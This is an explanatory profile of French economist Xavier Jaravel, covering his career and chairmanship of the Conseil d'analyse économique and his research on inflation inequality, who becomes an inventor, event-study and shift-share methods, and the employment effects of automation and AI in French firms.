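# Xavier Jaravel: career, research and role in French economic policy

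## Who is Xavier Jaravel, and how did he become an LSE professor?

Xavier Jaravel (born 26 September 1989) is a French economist and a professor of economics at the London School of Economics (LSE). He chairs the Council of Economic Analysis (Conseil d'analyse économique, or CAE), a group of academic economists attached to the French Prime Minister's office that publishes policy advice. He researches innovation, inflation, trade and inequality, as well as statistical methods for distinguishing causation from correlation. Since 2020 he has also published on how automation and, more recently, artificial intelligence affect jobs in France.

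Jaravel became chairman of the French Council of Economic Advisors (CAE) in March 2025, for a five-year term. He succeeded Camille Landais, the director of the LSE research centre STICERD, according to STICERD's *Xavier Jaravel appointed Chairman of the French Council of Economic Advisors* (2025). He still held the post on 9 September 2026, when the economy minister, Roland Lescure, attended the launch, at a Paris bookshop, of a book Jaravel wrote with Emmanuel Monnet, according to La Lettre's *Roland Lescure et Éric Lombard se rassurent loin des voyants au rouge* (2026). His French title is *président délégué*, which English-language biographies translate as "chairman" or "president". He also co-chairs the Franco-German Council of Economic Experts, according to *Xavier Jaravel*, his contributor page at the British defence think tank RUSI.

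### Sciences Po and Harvard

Jaravel studied economics and political science at Sciences Po in Paris from 2008 to 2011 and graduated summa cum laude. He then did a PhD at Harvard from 2012 to 2016. These dates come from his September 2023 CV on the London School of Economics website (*Xavier Jaravel*).

Jaravel gives the subject of his doctorate as "Business Economics", a programme that provides the full training of an economics PhD. Harvard Business School and the university's economics department run it together, according to Harvard University's *Doctor of Philosophy (Ph.D.)*. Students can specialise in econometrics, labour economics, public economics or pure theory, and can also work with the Business School's faculty and study questions about firms. The Graduate School of Arts and Sciences awards the degree, and Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Business Economics* lists the LSE among the places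 where graduates have found faculty posts. The bibliographic database IDEAS/RePEc, in *Xavier Jaravel*, lists his doctorate under Harvard's Department of Economics.

Jaravel's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Innovation*, dates from May 2016. Its entry in Harvard's DASH repository, *Jaravel, Xavier*, lists six other economists, evidently his committee: Raj Chetty, Philippe Aghion, Edward Glaeser, Lawrence Katz, Josh Lerner and Marc Melitz. All four chapters are about the United States over the preceding twenty years. In the first, Jaravel used detailed retail data to argue that new products had mostly benefited richer households. In the fourth, he used records on more than 1.2 million inventors to study who becomes one, and found that children of poor parents rarely do.

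The two middle chapters concern how the American innovation system works, and one of them is about teams. The value of a good collaborator is hard to measure because able inventors tend to find able partners, so a simple comparison would confuse the partner's contribution with the inventor's own ability. Jaravel addressed this by studying the premature deaths of 4,714 inventors, which ended working partnerships for reasons that had little to do with how the work was going. Eight years after such a death, the surviving co-inventors' earnings were down by 4% and their patents, weighted by citations, by 15%. He ruled out disruption at the firm as the main explanation. The losses were larger in close-knit teams and fell mainly on joint inventions, so he concluded that inventors build up "team-specific capital", a shared way of working that loses its value when the team ends.

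The other middle chapter is about patent trolls, firms that make no products and buy patents to assert them against other companies. Jaravel used the fact that the US patent office assigns applications to examiners at random, and that some examiners are more willing than others to approve small advances with vaguely worded claims. He found that trolls bought and asserted patents granted by these examiners, while ordinary firms did not. A rough comparison of costs and benefits led him to suggest that spending more on the quality of examination would have large returns for society.

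In each of these chapters he looked for a natural experiment, an event that resembled an experiment but that nobody had arranged for research. He took the same approach in much of his later work, and the jury of the 2021 prize singled it out.

### Stanford, a year at Harvard, and the LSE

After his doctorate, Jaravel was a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research from June 2016 to May 2017. He became an assistant professor at the LSE in June 2017. While in that post, he was also a visiting scholar in Harvard's economics department until June 2018, having started there the same month he joined the LSE.

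Jaravel was promoted to associate professor with tenure in April 2020, less than three years after he started. By then most of his thesis was in print. The chapter on teams had come out in the *American Economic Review* in 2018, and the chapters on retail products and on inventors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2019. Both journals are among the most selective in economics. The work on patent trolls, which had become a joint paper with Josh Feng, appeared in *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2020.

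Jaravel became a full professor in 2024, though several biographies still online call him an associate professor. Other evidence fits that date. In September 2023 he still gave his rank as associate professor. Centre for Economic Performance's *Xavier Jaravel*, a profile at another LSE research centre, calls him "Professor" but still lists him as an ordinary member of the CAE, which dates the text to before March 2025. When a committee of the French parliament heard him on 2 April 2025, its president introduced him as an LSE professor, according to Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2025). Conseil d'analyse économique's *Xavier Jaravel* gives the new rank in its heading and the old one in the paragraph below.

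Jaravel sat on the editorial board of the *Review of Economic Studies* from January 2019 to December 2022, then became a co-editor of *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which had published his patent paper. He has been a visiting scholar at the Collège de France in Paris since 2015. From late 2020 to April 2022, during much of his time as associate professor, he was on secondment to the French finance ministry's inspectorate in Paris.

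### The 2021 prize and other distinctions

Jaravel became known to a wider French public by winning the Prix du meilleur jeune économiste (Best Young Economist prize). The newspaper *Le Monde* and the Cercle des économistes, an association of French economists, created the prize in 2000 and award it every year. Earlier winners include Thomas Piketty, Esther Duflo, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman.

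*Le Monde* published the prize's 2021 rules in December 2020, alongside *L'économie au feu de la pandémie* (2020), an essay by Cartapanis, the head of the jury, and Lorenzi, the head of the Cercle. The prize was open to French economists at universities or *grandes écoles* in France or abroad who were under 41 on 1 June 2021. (Jaravel describes it on his CV as a prize for economists under 40, which is slightly inaccurate.) Their work had to be applied and useful in public debate, and they had to show what they had contributed, beyond their academic output, to economic policy or to decisions in government or business. Candidates entered themselves by submitting a CV, the five publications they considered most representative and a summary of up to one page.

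Selection then went through two rounds. Members of the Cercle picked ten candidates from the files and chose the finalists among them, and a joint jury of the Cercle and *Le Monde* voted on the winner, according to the announcement that the business outlet Financial Afrik carried. Jaravel was 31 when he received the prize on 31 May 2021. The three other nominees were all several years older, as Sorbonne Center for Economics' *Josselin Thuilliez nominated for the 2021 Best Young Economist Award* shows:

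- Aurélie Ouss, 37, an assistant professor in the criminology department of the University of Pennsylvania
- Vincent Pons, 37, an associate professor at Harvard Business School, who won the prize the following year
- Josselin Thuilliez, 38, a research director at the French national research centre, the CNRS, who works on disease and poverty

The organisers described Jaravel's work by theme, without naming papers. They cited his research on what drives innovation, including the social origins of inventors, and on its effects across the economy. They also cited his quasi-experimental studies, which used chance events, as his thesis had, and very detailed data on patents, products and imports. He had used them to show that innovation affects inequality by changing the relative prices of goods. Finally, the organisers cited his work on how the trade war between the United States and China had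 affected consumers. They did not mention automation, although he had circulated a first paper on it in 2020.

On the second criterion, the organisers called him very active in public debate, both in France and in the English-language press. But he had only recently begun official policy work when applications closed at the end of January, having joined the CAE in September 2020 and the finance inspectorate in November. His academic record must therefore have mattered a great deal in the decision. The prize has also been common among the CAE's leaders. Philippe Martin, who chaired the council when Jaravel won, had received it in 2002, and Landais in 2016.

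In 2019, Jaravel won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, a British award for early-career researchers. A European Research Council Starting Grant funds his project "Prices and Inequality" from 2022 to 2026. His 2023 book on widening access to innovation won a French prize for economics books.

Many of his biographies call him the most cited young economist in the world. STICERD repeated the claim when he took over the CAE, and attributed it to the 2025 IDEAS/RePEc ranking. *Xavier Jaravel*, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is more exact and describes him as the academic economist with the most citations in 2024 among those whose first publication dates from the last ten years. "Young" therefore refers to the length of a publishing career. Another profile titled *Xavier Jaravel*, by the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, drops this condition and wrongly calls him the most cited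 academic researcher in the world. The earliest article on his CV is from 2015, so he was near the end of the ten-year window in 2024 and should by now have left it. Citations are also an uneven measure of influence, and some of his probably come from papers on method, which other researchers cite whatever their own subject is.

### Co-authors

Jaravel mostly publishes with others. Of the 18 publications on his 2023 CV, he wrote only three alone and a large share of the rest with a few regular co-authors.

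Jaravel's oldest collaboration is with Philippe Aghion, one of the economists on his thesis. Aghion teaches at the Collège de France and the business school INSEAD, and received the Nobel prize in economics in 2025 for work with Peter Howitt on creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms push out old ones. In November 2026 he became an honorary member of the council that Jaravel chairs, according to the Conseil d'analyse économique's *Philippe Aghion, prix Nobel, devient membre d'honneur du CAE*. The two first published together in 2015, while Jaravel was a doctoral student, in an article on how knowledge spreads between innovators and what that means for growth. They later wrote a paper with Torsten Persson and Dorothée Rouzet on education and military rivalry between states.

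Aghion and Jaravel's best-known joint project is on automation, with two other French economists, Simon Bunel and Céline Antonin. The four issued a first study of French industry in 2020, then a survey of research on automation and labour demand (how much labour employers want to hire at given wages), and in 2023 a paper on local labour markets. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel turned to artificial intelligence in a 2025 study with Thomas Mikaelsen, Alexandra Roulet and Jakob Søgaard.

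With Kirill Borusyak, Jaravel has worked mainly on research methods and trade. Their paper with Peter Hull, *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, first circulated in 2018 and was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2022. A shift-share design estimates causal effects by combining common shocks with each unit's prior exposure to them. For example, if furniture imports surge nationwide, a district where many people make furniture is more exposed than one where few do, and a researcher can use that difference to estimate how imports affect employment. The method is popular and easy to misuse, and in 2025 the three published a practical guide to it in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

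Borusyak and Jaravel also wrote, with Jann Spiess, a paper on event studies, which follow outcomes before and after an event, such as a firm's investment in machinery, and compare them with those of units not yet or never affected. It appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024. Their work on trade asks who gains and who loses from it. One article has the title *Are Trade Wars Class Wars?*

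The last group, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty, Neviana Petkova and John Van Reenen, grew out of the thesis chapter on inventors. Bell and Petkova also co-wrote the published version of the chapter about teams with him. In 2019 the five published *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* and a companion article, first given as a lecture to the European Economic Association in 2017. In the companion article, they compared cutting taxes on inventors' income with exposing more children to innovation as ways to get more inventors. For a summary in an LSE magazine, they used the phrase "Lost Einsteins" to describe people who might have made important inventions had they grown up closer to others who did.

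## What has he found about innovation and inflation?

Jaravel's research on prices begins with his doubt that new products eventually benefit everyone, as economists have long expected. In the usual account, rich households buy a new product first, firms learn to make it cheaply, and it reaches the mass market, as cars and street lighting did. But many markets serve separate groups of customers, so a new product in one may never reach people who shop in another. If firms innovate mainly for richer customers, poorer households may face higher inflation, which the national rate will not show because it averages over everyone. Economists use the term "inflation inequality" for the difference in inflation rates between richer and poorer households that arises because they buy different things.

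### New products and the prices that richer households pay

Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, studied American shops from 2004 to 2015 and found that prices rose more slowly for richer households. He explains this in four steps:

1. Incomes grow, and grow fastest at the top, so spending on premium goods rises faster than spending on basic ones.
2. Firms launch new products where spending is rising.
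3. The new products compete with those already on the shelf, and sellers accept smaller markups, the margin between price and cost.
4. Prices of premium goods therefore rise more slowly, which mostly helps the richer households that buy them.

He illustrates this with organic food, whose sales grew by 11.2% a year over the period, against 2.8% for food as a whole. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food also held down the official food price index. Food stamps rise with that index, so they increased by less, although most people who receive them do not buy organic products.

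The evidence comes mainly from the market research company Nielsen. About 50,000 households scanned the barcode of everything they bought, and more than 45,000 stores supplied sales records. Jaravel found that prices of products on sale in consecutive years rose by 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21% for the richest fifth. The gap of 0.66 percentage points widened to 0.88 when he included the value to shoppers of having more products to choose from.

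With annual inflation of 1.87% for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21% for the richest fifth, shop goods that initially cost $100 would cost $120.35 and $112.78 respectively after ten years, a difference of 6.7%. But these goods are a modest part of any household's budget. Across everything households buy, including housing and health care, Jaravel put annual inflation at 2.20% for the poorest fifth and 1.86% for the richest. At those rates, $100 of purchases would cost $124.31 and $120.24 after ten years, a difference of 3.4%.

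The gap across all spending may look smaller partly because the data are coarser. The scanner data distinguish more than 2.2 million barcodes, while the data on all spending have only 256 categories, each of which mixes cheap brands with expensive ones. In *Income-specific Price Indices*, a presentation to American statisticians, Jaravel (2020) sorted the same spending into 22 categories instead of 256, and almost four-fifths of the gap disappeared. Earlier researchers had used broader categories and found little inflation inequality.

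### Did demand cause the lower prices?

In the scanner data, the parts of the market that grew fastest had more new products and lower inflation. Growing demand may not have caused either, because better or cheaper products also attract more spending. To isolate the effect of demand, Jaravel used changes in demand that came from population growth rather than from the products themselves.

He divided American households into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children, and recorded what each group bought in 2004–06. He then calculated how demand for each type of product would have changed if every group had kept its shopping habits and only its size had changed. This is a shift-share design, and the formula is short:

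Zₗ = Σₕ sₕₗ × gₕ

Here Zₗ is the predicted growth in demand for product type l, sₕₗ is group h's initial share of that product type's sales, and gₕ is the growth of the group's population. When population changes made demand grow one percentage point faster, inflation for existing products was 0.42 points lower, or 0.62 points lower counting new products. Falling markups explained between half and all of the effect on existing products, depending on how he assumed firms compete.

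Jaravel also compared states and found that a market's initial size, unlike its growth, was not linked to lower inflation. The gains therefore go to the households whose spending is rising fastest. If size had the same effect as growth, the middle class would gain most, since it does most of the spending.

This could explain about half of the inflation gap. From the actual changes in American incomes, Jaravel predicted a gap of 0.34 percentage points a year, compared with the 0.66 he had measured, so other causes may account for the rest. The economists David Argente and Munseob Lee had attributed the gap to the Great Recession, when households changed what they bought. Jaravel replied that the gap existed before, during and after the recession, and that it was just as large when he held each group's basket of goods fixed.

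His estimates could still be wrong if the groups that grew fastest bought products that were unusual in some other way. For example, older groups grew quickly, and firms may find it harder to sell new brands to older people. He therefore repeated the analysis using only differences within age groups and found similar results. I find the causal evidence for groceries and household goods fairly convincing, but it does not extend far beyond them, and Jaravel accepts that the traditional story may hold for cars or electronics.

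### A price index for each income group

In *Inflation inequality*, a review of the field, Jaravel (2021) concluded that the direction of innovation was a significant cause of the American gap. Contrary to common belief, trade had similar effects on the prices that rich and poor households paid. He then built price indices that statistical agencies could adopt without collecting new data.

In *Distributional Consumer Price Indices* (2024), Jaravel built these indices from the official American prices and formula, changing only the weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each category by its share of consumer spending. Jaravel uses the government's household spending survey to divide that weight between groups. If the richest 5% of households account for 25% of car purchases, for example, he gives them 25% of the weight of cars. He repeats this for every category to produce a basket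 for each group, then applies the official formula to each basket. The indices begin in 2002, and he can update them within hours of each monthly release.

They change the picture of real incomes, especially at the bottom. Between 2002 and 2019, the real income of the poorest fifth of households grew by 7.8% according to the official index, but by only 2.4% according to their own. For the richest fifth, growth was 25.5% instead of 24.6%. The income gap between the two groups therefore widened by 22.6% (1.255 ÷ 1.024), not 15.6% (1.246 ÷ 1.078). Other measures of inequality shift in the same direction, and the gap in after-tax income grows instead of shrinking:

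| Change in the ratio of the richest to the poorest fifth, 2002–2019 | Same index for everyone | Index for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | +15.6% | +22.6% |
| Consumption | +2.1% | +8.1% |
| National income before tax | +17.1% | +24.1% |
| National income after tax | −2.0% | +3.8% |

The choice of index also affects who counts as poor. If the poverty line had risen with the prices that poor households face, another 2.3 million Americans would have been below it by the end of 2023. Jaravel argues that they should have access to programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He, Christopher Wimer and Sophie Collyer had earlier also used scanner data to estimate the number at 3.2 million for 2018, a figure he called only suggestive.

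The Bureau does not record which brands each group buys, so the new indices leave out differences within categories and may understate the gap. Innovation can help explain why premium groceries became relatively cheaper, but much of the gap in the overall cost of living has other causes. Rent, vehicles, airline fares, cigarettes and electricity account for more than 60% of the gap between the richest and poorest fifths from 2002 to 2023. Cigarette prices rose because of taxes, and product launches are unlikely to explain rents.

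### The inflation of 2021–23

When inflation surged after the pandemic, middle-income American households faced the highest inflation, a departure from the long-run pattern. Jaravel found that between May 2020 and May 2022, prices rose by about 13% for the poorest households, 14.5% for those in the middle and 14% for the richest. Petrol and vehicles explain the whole difference, since middle-class households spend a larger share of their budgets on them. Chien (2026) also used broad spending categories in *U.S. Inflation Inequality between 2010 and 2023* and found that inflation inequality had stayed stable or even declined over that longer period.

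Scanner data show a different pattern, because the prices of cheap brands rose fastest, which economists call "cheapflation". Cavallo and Kryvtsov found it in food prices at 91 retailers in ten countries (*Price Discounts and Cheapflation during the Post-Pandemic Inflation Surge*). In Britain, Chen, Levell and O'Connell studied food, drink and household goods from mid-2021 to mid-2023 (*Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge*, 2026). Prices of the cheapest products in each category rose by about a third, and those of the most expensive by about a fifth. As a result, the tenth of households that spent least faced about 7.5 percentage points more inflation over the period than the tenth that spent most. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern in earlier periods back to 2012, so the steady gap that Jaravel measured in the United States is not a general rule.

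Sangani (2026), in *Cheapflation Cycles*, offers an explanation based on costs rather than innovation. When ingredients become more expensive, firms tend to raise the price of every brand by a similar dollar amount. An extra 50 cents adds 10% to the price of a $5 jar of coffee but only 5% to the price of a $10 jar. Poorer households buy more of the cheap brands, so their inflation rate responds more to changes in costs. Sangani finds that this accounts for the surges in inflation inequality in both the Great Recession and 2021–23.

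This mechanism could explain the swings instead of Jaravel's, but the two can also operate together. Costs rise and fall, whereas growing demand for premium goods could sustain a gap for many years. Rising costs may still account for some of the gap that Jaravel measured from 2004 to 2015, since his mechanism explains only about half of it.

Inflation also varies more within income groups than between them. O'Flaherty (2026) ranked American households by their grocery inflation in *A New Reason to Hate Grocery Inflation*. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 1.4 percentage points in 2019 and 4 points in 2022, while differences between income groups are usually below half a point a year. Two households with the same income can have very different inflation rates just because they prefer different brands, so an index for each income group would still misstate the cost of living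 for many people.

### Who gets to invent

Jaravel has also studied who takes part in innovation. For *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, he and his four co-authors linked patent records to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. The gap persisted among children with similar maths scores early in school, so early ability could not fully explain it.

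To find out whether surroundings mattered, the five economists studied children whose families had moved. Those who moved to an area with many inventors while young were more likely to become inventors. Children also tended to patent in the same technologies as the inventors around them, and girls were more likely to do so if those inventors were women. Generally better schools would not produce such a specific pattern, so the economists favoured explanations such as role models and personal contacts.

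Jaravel's study of co-inventors' deaths suggests that inventors depend heavily on team-specific capital. If so, entering the profession is not enough for a talented newcomer, who also needs good colleagues and time with them.

Jaravel used such findings to argue for education and wider access to innovative careers as ways to increase innovation in his prize-winning 2023 book, *Marie Curie habite dans le Morbihan* ("Marie Curie lives in Morbihan"). The title suggests that a future great scientist may be growing up in a place like Morbihan, a department in Brittany far from the leading laboratories. He made this case again in 2025 in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier*, an article for the International Monetary Fund.

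According to the inventor study, the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. Growth would not quadruple, however, because some of the new inventors would pursue the same ideas and good ideas may become harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that inventions raise productivity by 1% a year and that the flow of useful ideas grows with the square root of the number of inventors. Doubling the number of inventors would raise annual productivity growth to about 1.4%. After ten years, productivity would be about 4% higher than otherwise, a modest but valuable gain.

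The study finds that women and people from poor families are as rare among inventors with highly cited patents as among inventors in general. If only the most gifted of them overcame the barriers, they would make up a larger share of the highly cited group. This is good evidence against the view that the missing inventors would have been mediocre.

Other objections are harder to answer. Many of the new inventors would otherwise have been doctors, engineers or managers, and the economy would lose that work. A mentoring scheme for millions of children may have less effect than growing up among inventors does, and the American results may not carry over fully to France. The evidence that talent goes to waste is strong, but estimates of the growth a policy could recover are much less certain.

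### Event studies and shift-share designs

Jaravel's papers on method deal with mistakes researchers can make when using natural experiments, including in studies of automation like his own. In *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess examined what goes wrong when an event reaches different places at different times.

Suppose one town opens a railway station in 2010 and gains 100 jobs every year from then on. A second town opens one in 2013 and gains 100 jobs in its first year. A standard regression estimates the second station's effect partly by comparing the two towns' gains in that year. Since both gained 100 jobs, the comparison shows no effect, although both stations created jobs. Borusyak and colleagues call this a "forbidden comparison". Such comparisons can lead the regression to count some long-run benefits with a minus sign.

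Their solution is to estimate each town's usual level of jobs and the general trend from year to year using only data from places that the event has not yet reached. The researcher adds the two to predict how many jobs a town would have had without a station. The effect is the actual number minus the prediction, and the researcher then averages these effects. The method still assumes that the towns would otherwise have followed parallel trends and did not react before the event.

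When the three economists applied the correction to data on American tax rebates, they estimated that households spent about 8% to 11% of the money in the first three months. The original method implied 16% to 23% because it gave too much weight to the first week, when spending jumped. Rebates may therefore stimulate the economy less than many models assume. Other researchers had already identified the problem of negative weights, and several had proposed remedies, but the new method gave considerably more precise estimates than the alternatives in this application.

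Researchers who use a shift-share design need to know which part of the calculation has to resemble an experiment. In the study of product innovation, shopping habits were not random, because older and younger people buy different things for many reasons. Borusyak, Peter Hull and Jaravel showed that the design can still work if the shocks, in this case the population growth of each group, are as good as random. Researchers can therefore focus their checks on the shocks, as Jaravel did when he compared groups of the same age.

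Shift-share designs can also make results look more certain than they are. Two products that sell to the same kinds of customers are affected by the same population changes, so they are not independent evidence. When Jaravel allowed for this in the study of product innovation, his margins of error grew only slightly.

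## What do his studies of automation and AI say about jobs?

Jaravel has used event studies and shift-share designs to test whether automation reduces employment. Automation can lower or raise employment because it affects labour demand in two opposite ways. Machines take over tasks that workers did, so a firm needs fewer people to produce the same amount (the displacement effect). They also lower the firm's costs or improve its products, so it sells more and needs people to produce the extra output (the productivity effect).

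Suppose a firm employs 100 workers and buys a machine that cuts the labour needed for each unit by 20%. If sales stay the same, it needs 80 workers. If sales rise by 10%, it needs 88 (100 × 0.8 × 1.1). It needs 100 if sales rise by 25%, and 104 if they rise by 30%.

Firms that automate can add jobs while their market as a whole loses them, because their extra sales may come at the expense of competitors. Economists call this business stealing. Suppose the firm has one rival of the same size and takes all of its 30% growth from it. The rival then needs only 70 workers, and the two firms together employ 174 people instead of 200. If both are French, France loses 26 jobs, but if the rival is abroad, France gains four.

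### French factories from 1995 to 2017

Jaravel's main study of automation, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2023), written with Aghion, Antonin and Bunel, combines payroll, accounting and customs records for French manufacturing. Its main measure is the value of a firm's industrial equipment, which covers far more than robots. It also uses imports of automated machines, imports of robots, and the electricity that drives motors on production lines.

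They began with event studies of firms that made unusually large investments, which multiplied the value of their equipment by about 2.7 on average. Relative to other firms in the same narrow industry, employment at these firms rose by about 22% at first and by about 49% after ten years. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the investment. Results for plants were similar.

But a firm with a full order book may buy machines and hire people at the same time, without the machines creating any of the jobs. The four economists therefore looked for changes in the cost of machines that did not depend on a French firm's own prospects. Firms that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main foreign supplier for 13.2 years on average, so if Dutch makers of food machinery become more productive, French firms that already buy from them benefit more than firms that buy elsewhere.

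They used a shift-share design. They measured how much each firm depended on its suppliers in 1996–2000, and inferred from purchases by other EU countries and Switzerland which suppliers had improved. Firms whose suppliers improved invested more, then sold more and employed more people. Firms' earlier growth was unrelated to their suppliers' later improvements, which makes it less likely that the firms with improving suppliers would have grown faster anyway.

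The estimates below show how employment changes when the value of machinery rises by 10%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Change in employment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, supplier design | +3.7% | +1.2% to +6.1% |
| Whole industries, supplier design | +9.3% | +5.9% to +12.7% |
| Whole industries, existing firms only | +5.9% | +0.7% to +11.0% |
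| Industries with more import competition, simple comparison | +4.0% | +3.0% to +5.1% |
| Industries with less import competition, simple comparison | +1.7% | −0.9% to +4.3% |

The industry estimate is more than twice as large as the estimate for single firms, which is surprising because business stealing between French firms should make it smaller. Aghion and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, although the ranges of the two estimates barely overlap. New firms explain part of the difference, since the industry estimate falls to 5.9% without them. The evidence is therefore more convincing on the sign of the industry effect than on its size.

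Aghion and colleagues attribute the positive industry effect to foreign competition. When a French firm in an industry open to trade lowers its prices, it can take customers from foreign producers, whose job losses do not appear in French data. In a sheltered industry, it mostly takes them from other French firms. The estimates for open and sheltered industries fit this account, but they come from a simple comparison of changes between 1996 and 2017, without the supplier design. The difference between the two estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

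### Unskilled workers, wages and prices

Employment of unskilled industrial workers also rose after firms invested, relative to firms that invested less, and by about as much as that of other workers. In absolute terms, low-skilled employment still fell. Aghion and colleagues split firms into two halves by how much they invested in the late 1990s. By 2017, low-skilled employment had fallen by about 33% in the half that invested more and by about 45% in the other half, while high-skilled employment had grown by about 140% and 60%, respectively.

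There were also signs of displacement. After investing, firms both created and eliminated more jobs, and they changed their mix of occupations. Investment in buildings had no such effect. Someone whose job disappeared could be worse off even though total employment grew. Workers also received a smaller share of the firm's value added, because output per worker rose while hourly wages stayed flat.

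Customers and owners gained more clearly. Export prices were about 10% lower four years after a large investment, and profits rose. Poorer households may benefit most from lower prices, because they buy more from industries that use a lot of machinery. This would have the opposite effect to the premium-product innovation Jaravel studied in American shops.

When a firm increased its machinery by 10%, employment at its French competitors fell by about 0.1%. That is a very small loss for each competitor, but most firms have many competitors.

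The same four economists also compared local areas in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023). They found that commuting zones with more investment gained jobs and higher wages. The rise in wages is compatible with the flat wages at individual firms. One firm can usually hire at the going rate, but when many firms in an area want more workers, that rate may rise.

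### Why robots may be different

In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo also studied French manufacturing and reached a less favourable conclusion. Of 55,390 firms, they identified 598 that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. These were only 1% of the firms but accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Employment at these firms grew by about 11% more than at similar firms, though production workers became a smaller share of their workforce.

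To measure the effect on rivals, the three economists calculated how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of firms that had bought robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment. For a rise of 20 points in adoption, the average in their data, they calculated that adopting firms added 0.7% to industry employment and their competitors' losses subtracted 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

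Both teams found that firms that automate hire more people and that their French competitors lose jobs, but they disagree about the total effect on employment. One reason may be that they studied different machines. Robots are a tiny part of spending on equipment, and may replace workers more directly than an improved food mixer does. Aghion and colleagues also found that employment rose at firms that imported robots. This agrees with what Acemoglu and colleagues found for firms that adopted robots, but does not show what happens to employment across a whole industry.

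Jaravel's study provides stronger evidence on cause and effect. Acemoglu and colleagues had no design comparable to its supplier design, and they acknowledge that firms with better growth prospects may be more likely to buy robots. They also leave out jobs that higher productivity in one industry may create in others. The French evidence suggests that machinery in general increases jobs in industries that compete internationally, but the effect of robots alone on the whole market remains uncertain.

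If French firms gain jobs mainly by taking customers from foreign firms, other countries can respond by investing too. Those job gains would then shrink, though customers would still benefit from lower prices. A policy that raises employment in one country might therefore not raise it if every country adopts the policy.

### AI in French firms before ChatGPT

Jaravel and five co-authors studied the same question for artificial intelligence in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). They used a French business survey of whether firms used AI and what for. They compared 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not, and followed employment from 2014 to 2022.

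The study used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in the two groups. After adoption, employment and sales both grew about 5% more at the adopting firms. For an average adopter, with 108 employees, that is about five extra jobs.

The six economists then grouped occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and how easily it could do those tasks without people. They expected employment to fall in the occupations that looked easiest to replace, but it rose. The effects also depended on what firms used AI for:

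| Occupations | Examples | Overall change | Uses of AI followed by growth | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and replaceable | Accountants, secretaries, telemarketers | Growth | Production, digital security | Slight decline with administrative processes |
| Exposed but harder to replace | Architects, graphic designers | Slight growth | Production, human resources | No change with logistics |
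| Little exposed | Cooks, roofers, housekeepers | No change | Production | Decline with marketing and sales |

A firm that uses AI for its paperwork may need fewer office staff, while one that uses it in production may sell more and then need more accountants as well. This would explain the pattern for replaceable occupations, though the study does not test it directly.

The results are imprecise. Aghion and colleagues give only a rounded figure for the average effect, and 232 adopters are a small group to divide among seven uses and three groups of occupations. The findings by occupation are also hard to reconcile. In their online appendix, they report that each group's share of employment stayed the same after adoption. All three groups should therefore have grown by about 5%, but the study found no growth in the least exposed group. Because the estimates are so noisy, the average increase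 deserves more confidence than the differences between uses.

### Were these firms going to grow anyway?

Firms that adopted AI were already larger and more productive per worker than other firms. They had 108 employees on average, against 35, and annual sales of €40.7 million, against €9.8 million. Engineers made up 18% of their staff, against 6% at other firms. A difference-in-differences comparison removes permanent gaps like these but not differences in growth prospects, and a firm that expects to expand may adopt AI for that reason. The period also includes the pandemic, which firms with good digital systems may have survived more easily.

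Aghion and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that simple comparisons and the supplier design gave similar results in the manufacturing study, where 1% more machinery raised jobs by an estimated 0.41% and 0.37% respectively. That is somewhat reassuring, but machinery and AI may attract different kinds of firms. The AI study also controls only for broad sectors, whereas the event studies of machinery compared firms within narrow industries.

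The study also covers only individual firms, so it cannot show whether adopters took business from their competitors. American research on wider effects has produced mixed results. Of the studies that Aghion and colleagues cite, one by Babina and others found that AI increased employment in whole industries. Two others compared local areas, and one found almost no effect on employment and the other found a decline.

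The most serious limit of the French estimates is that they cover adoption only up to 2020, before the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request. Most of the firms bought ready-made software for narrower purposes, such as analysing data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the tasks these models can complete, mostly in software, has been rising fast. Such systems could have much larger displacement and productivity effects than the earlier software, so the French estimates provide little evidence about the balance between the two effects today.

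The French Treasury, DG Trésor, has more recently concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest. It reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries. Adopters in Jaravel's study were also concentrated in IT, among other sectors, so growth there before 2022 may not have lasted. The Treasury also cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people said that AI puts jobs at risk.

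### The case for optimism, in two versions

Jaravel, Aghion and Bunel presented their findings to a general audience in January 2025, in Project Syndicate's *What AI Means for Growth and Jobs*. They disagreed with economists' predictions that AI will do little for productivity and will reduce employment.

On productivity, they first discussed a study of customer-service agents at an American software firm. Agents with an AI assistant were almost 14% more productive in the first month, and about 25% more productive after three. The article then gives estimates for the whole economy from a 2024 paper by Aghion and Bunel, which Jaravel did not co-write. The two compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

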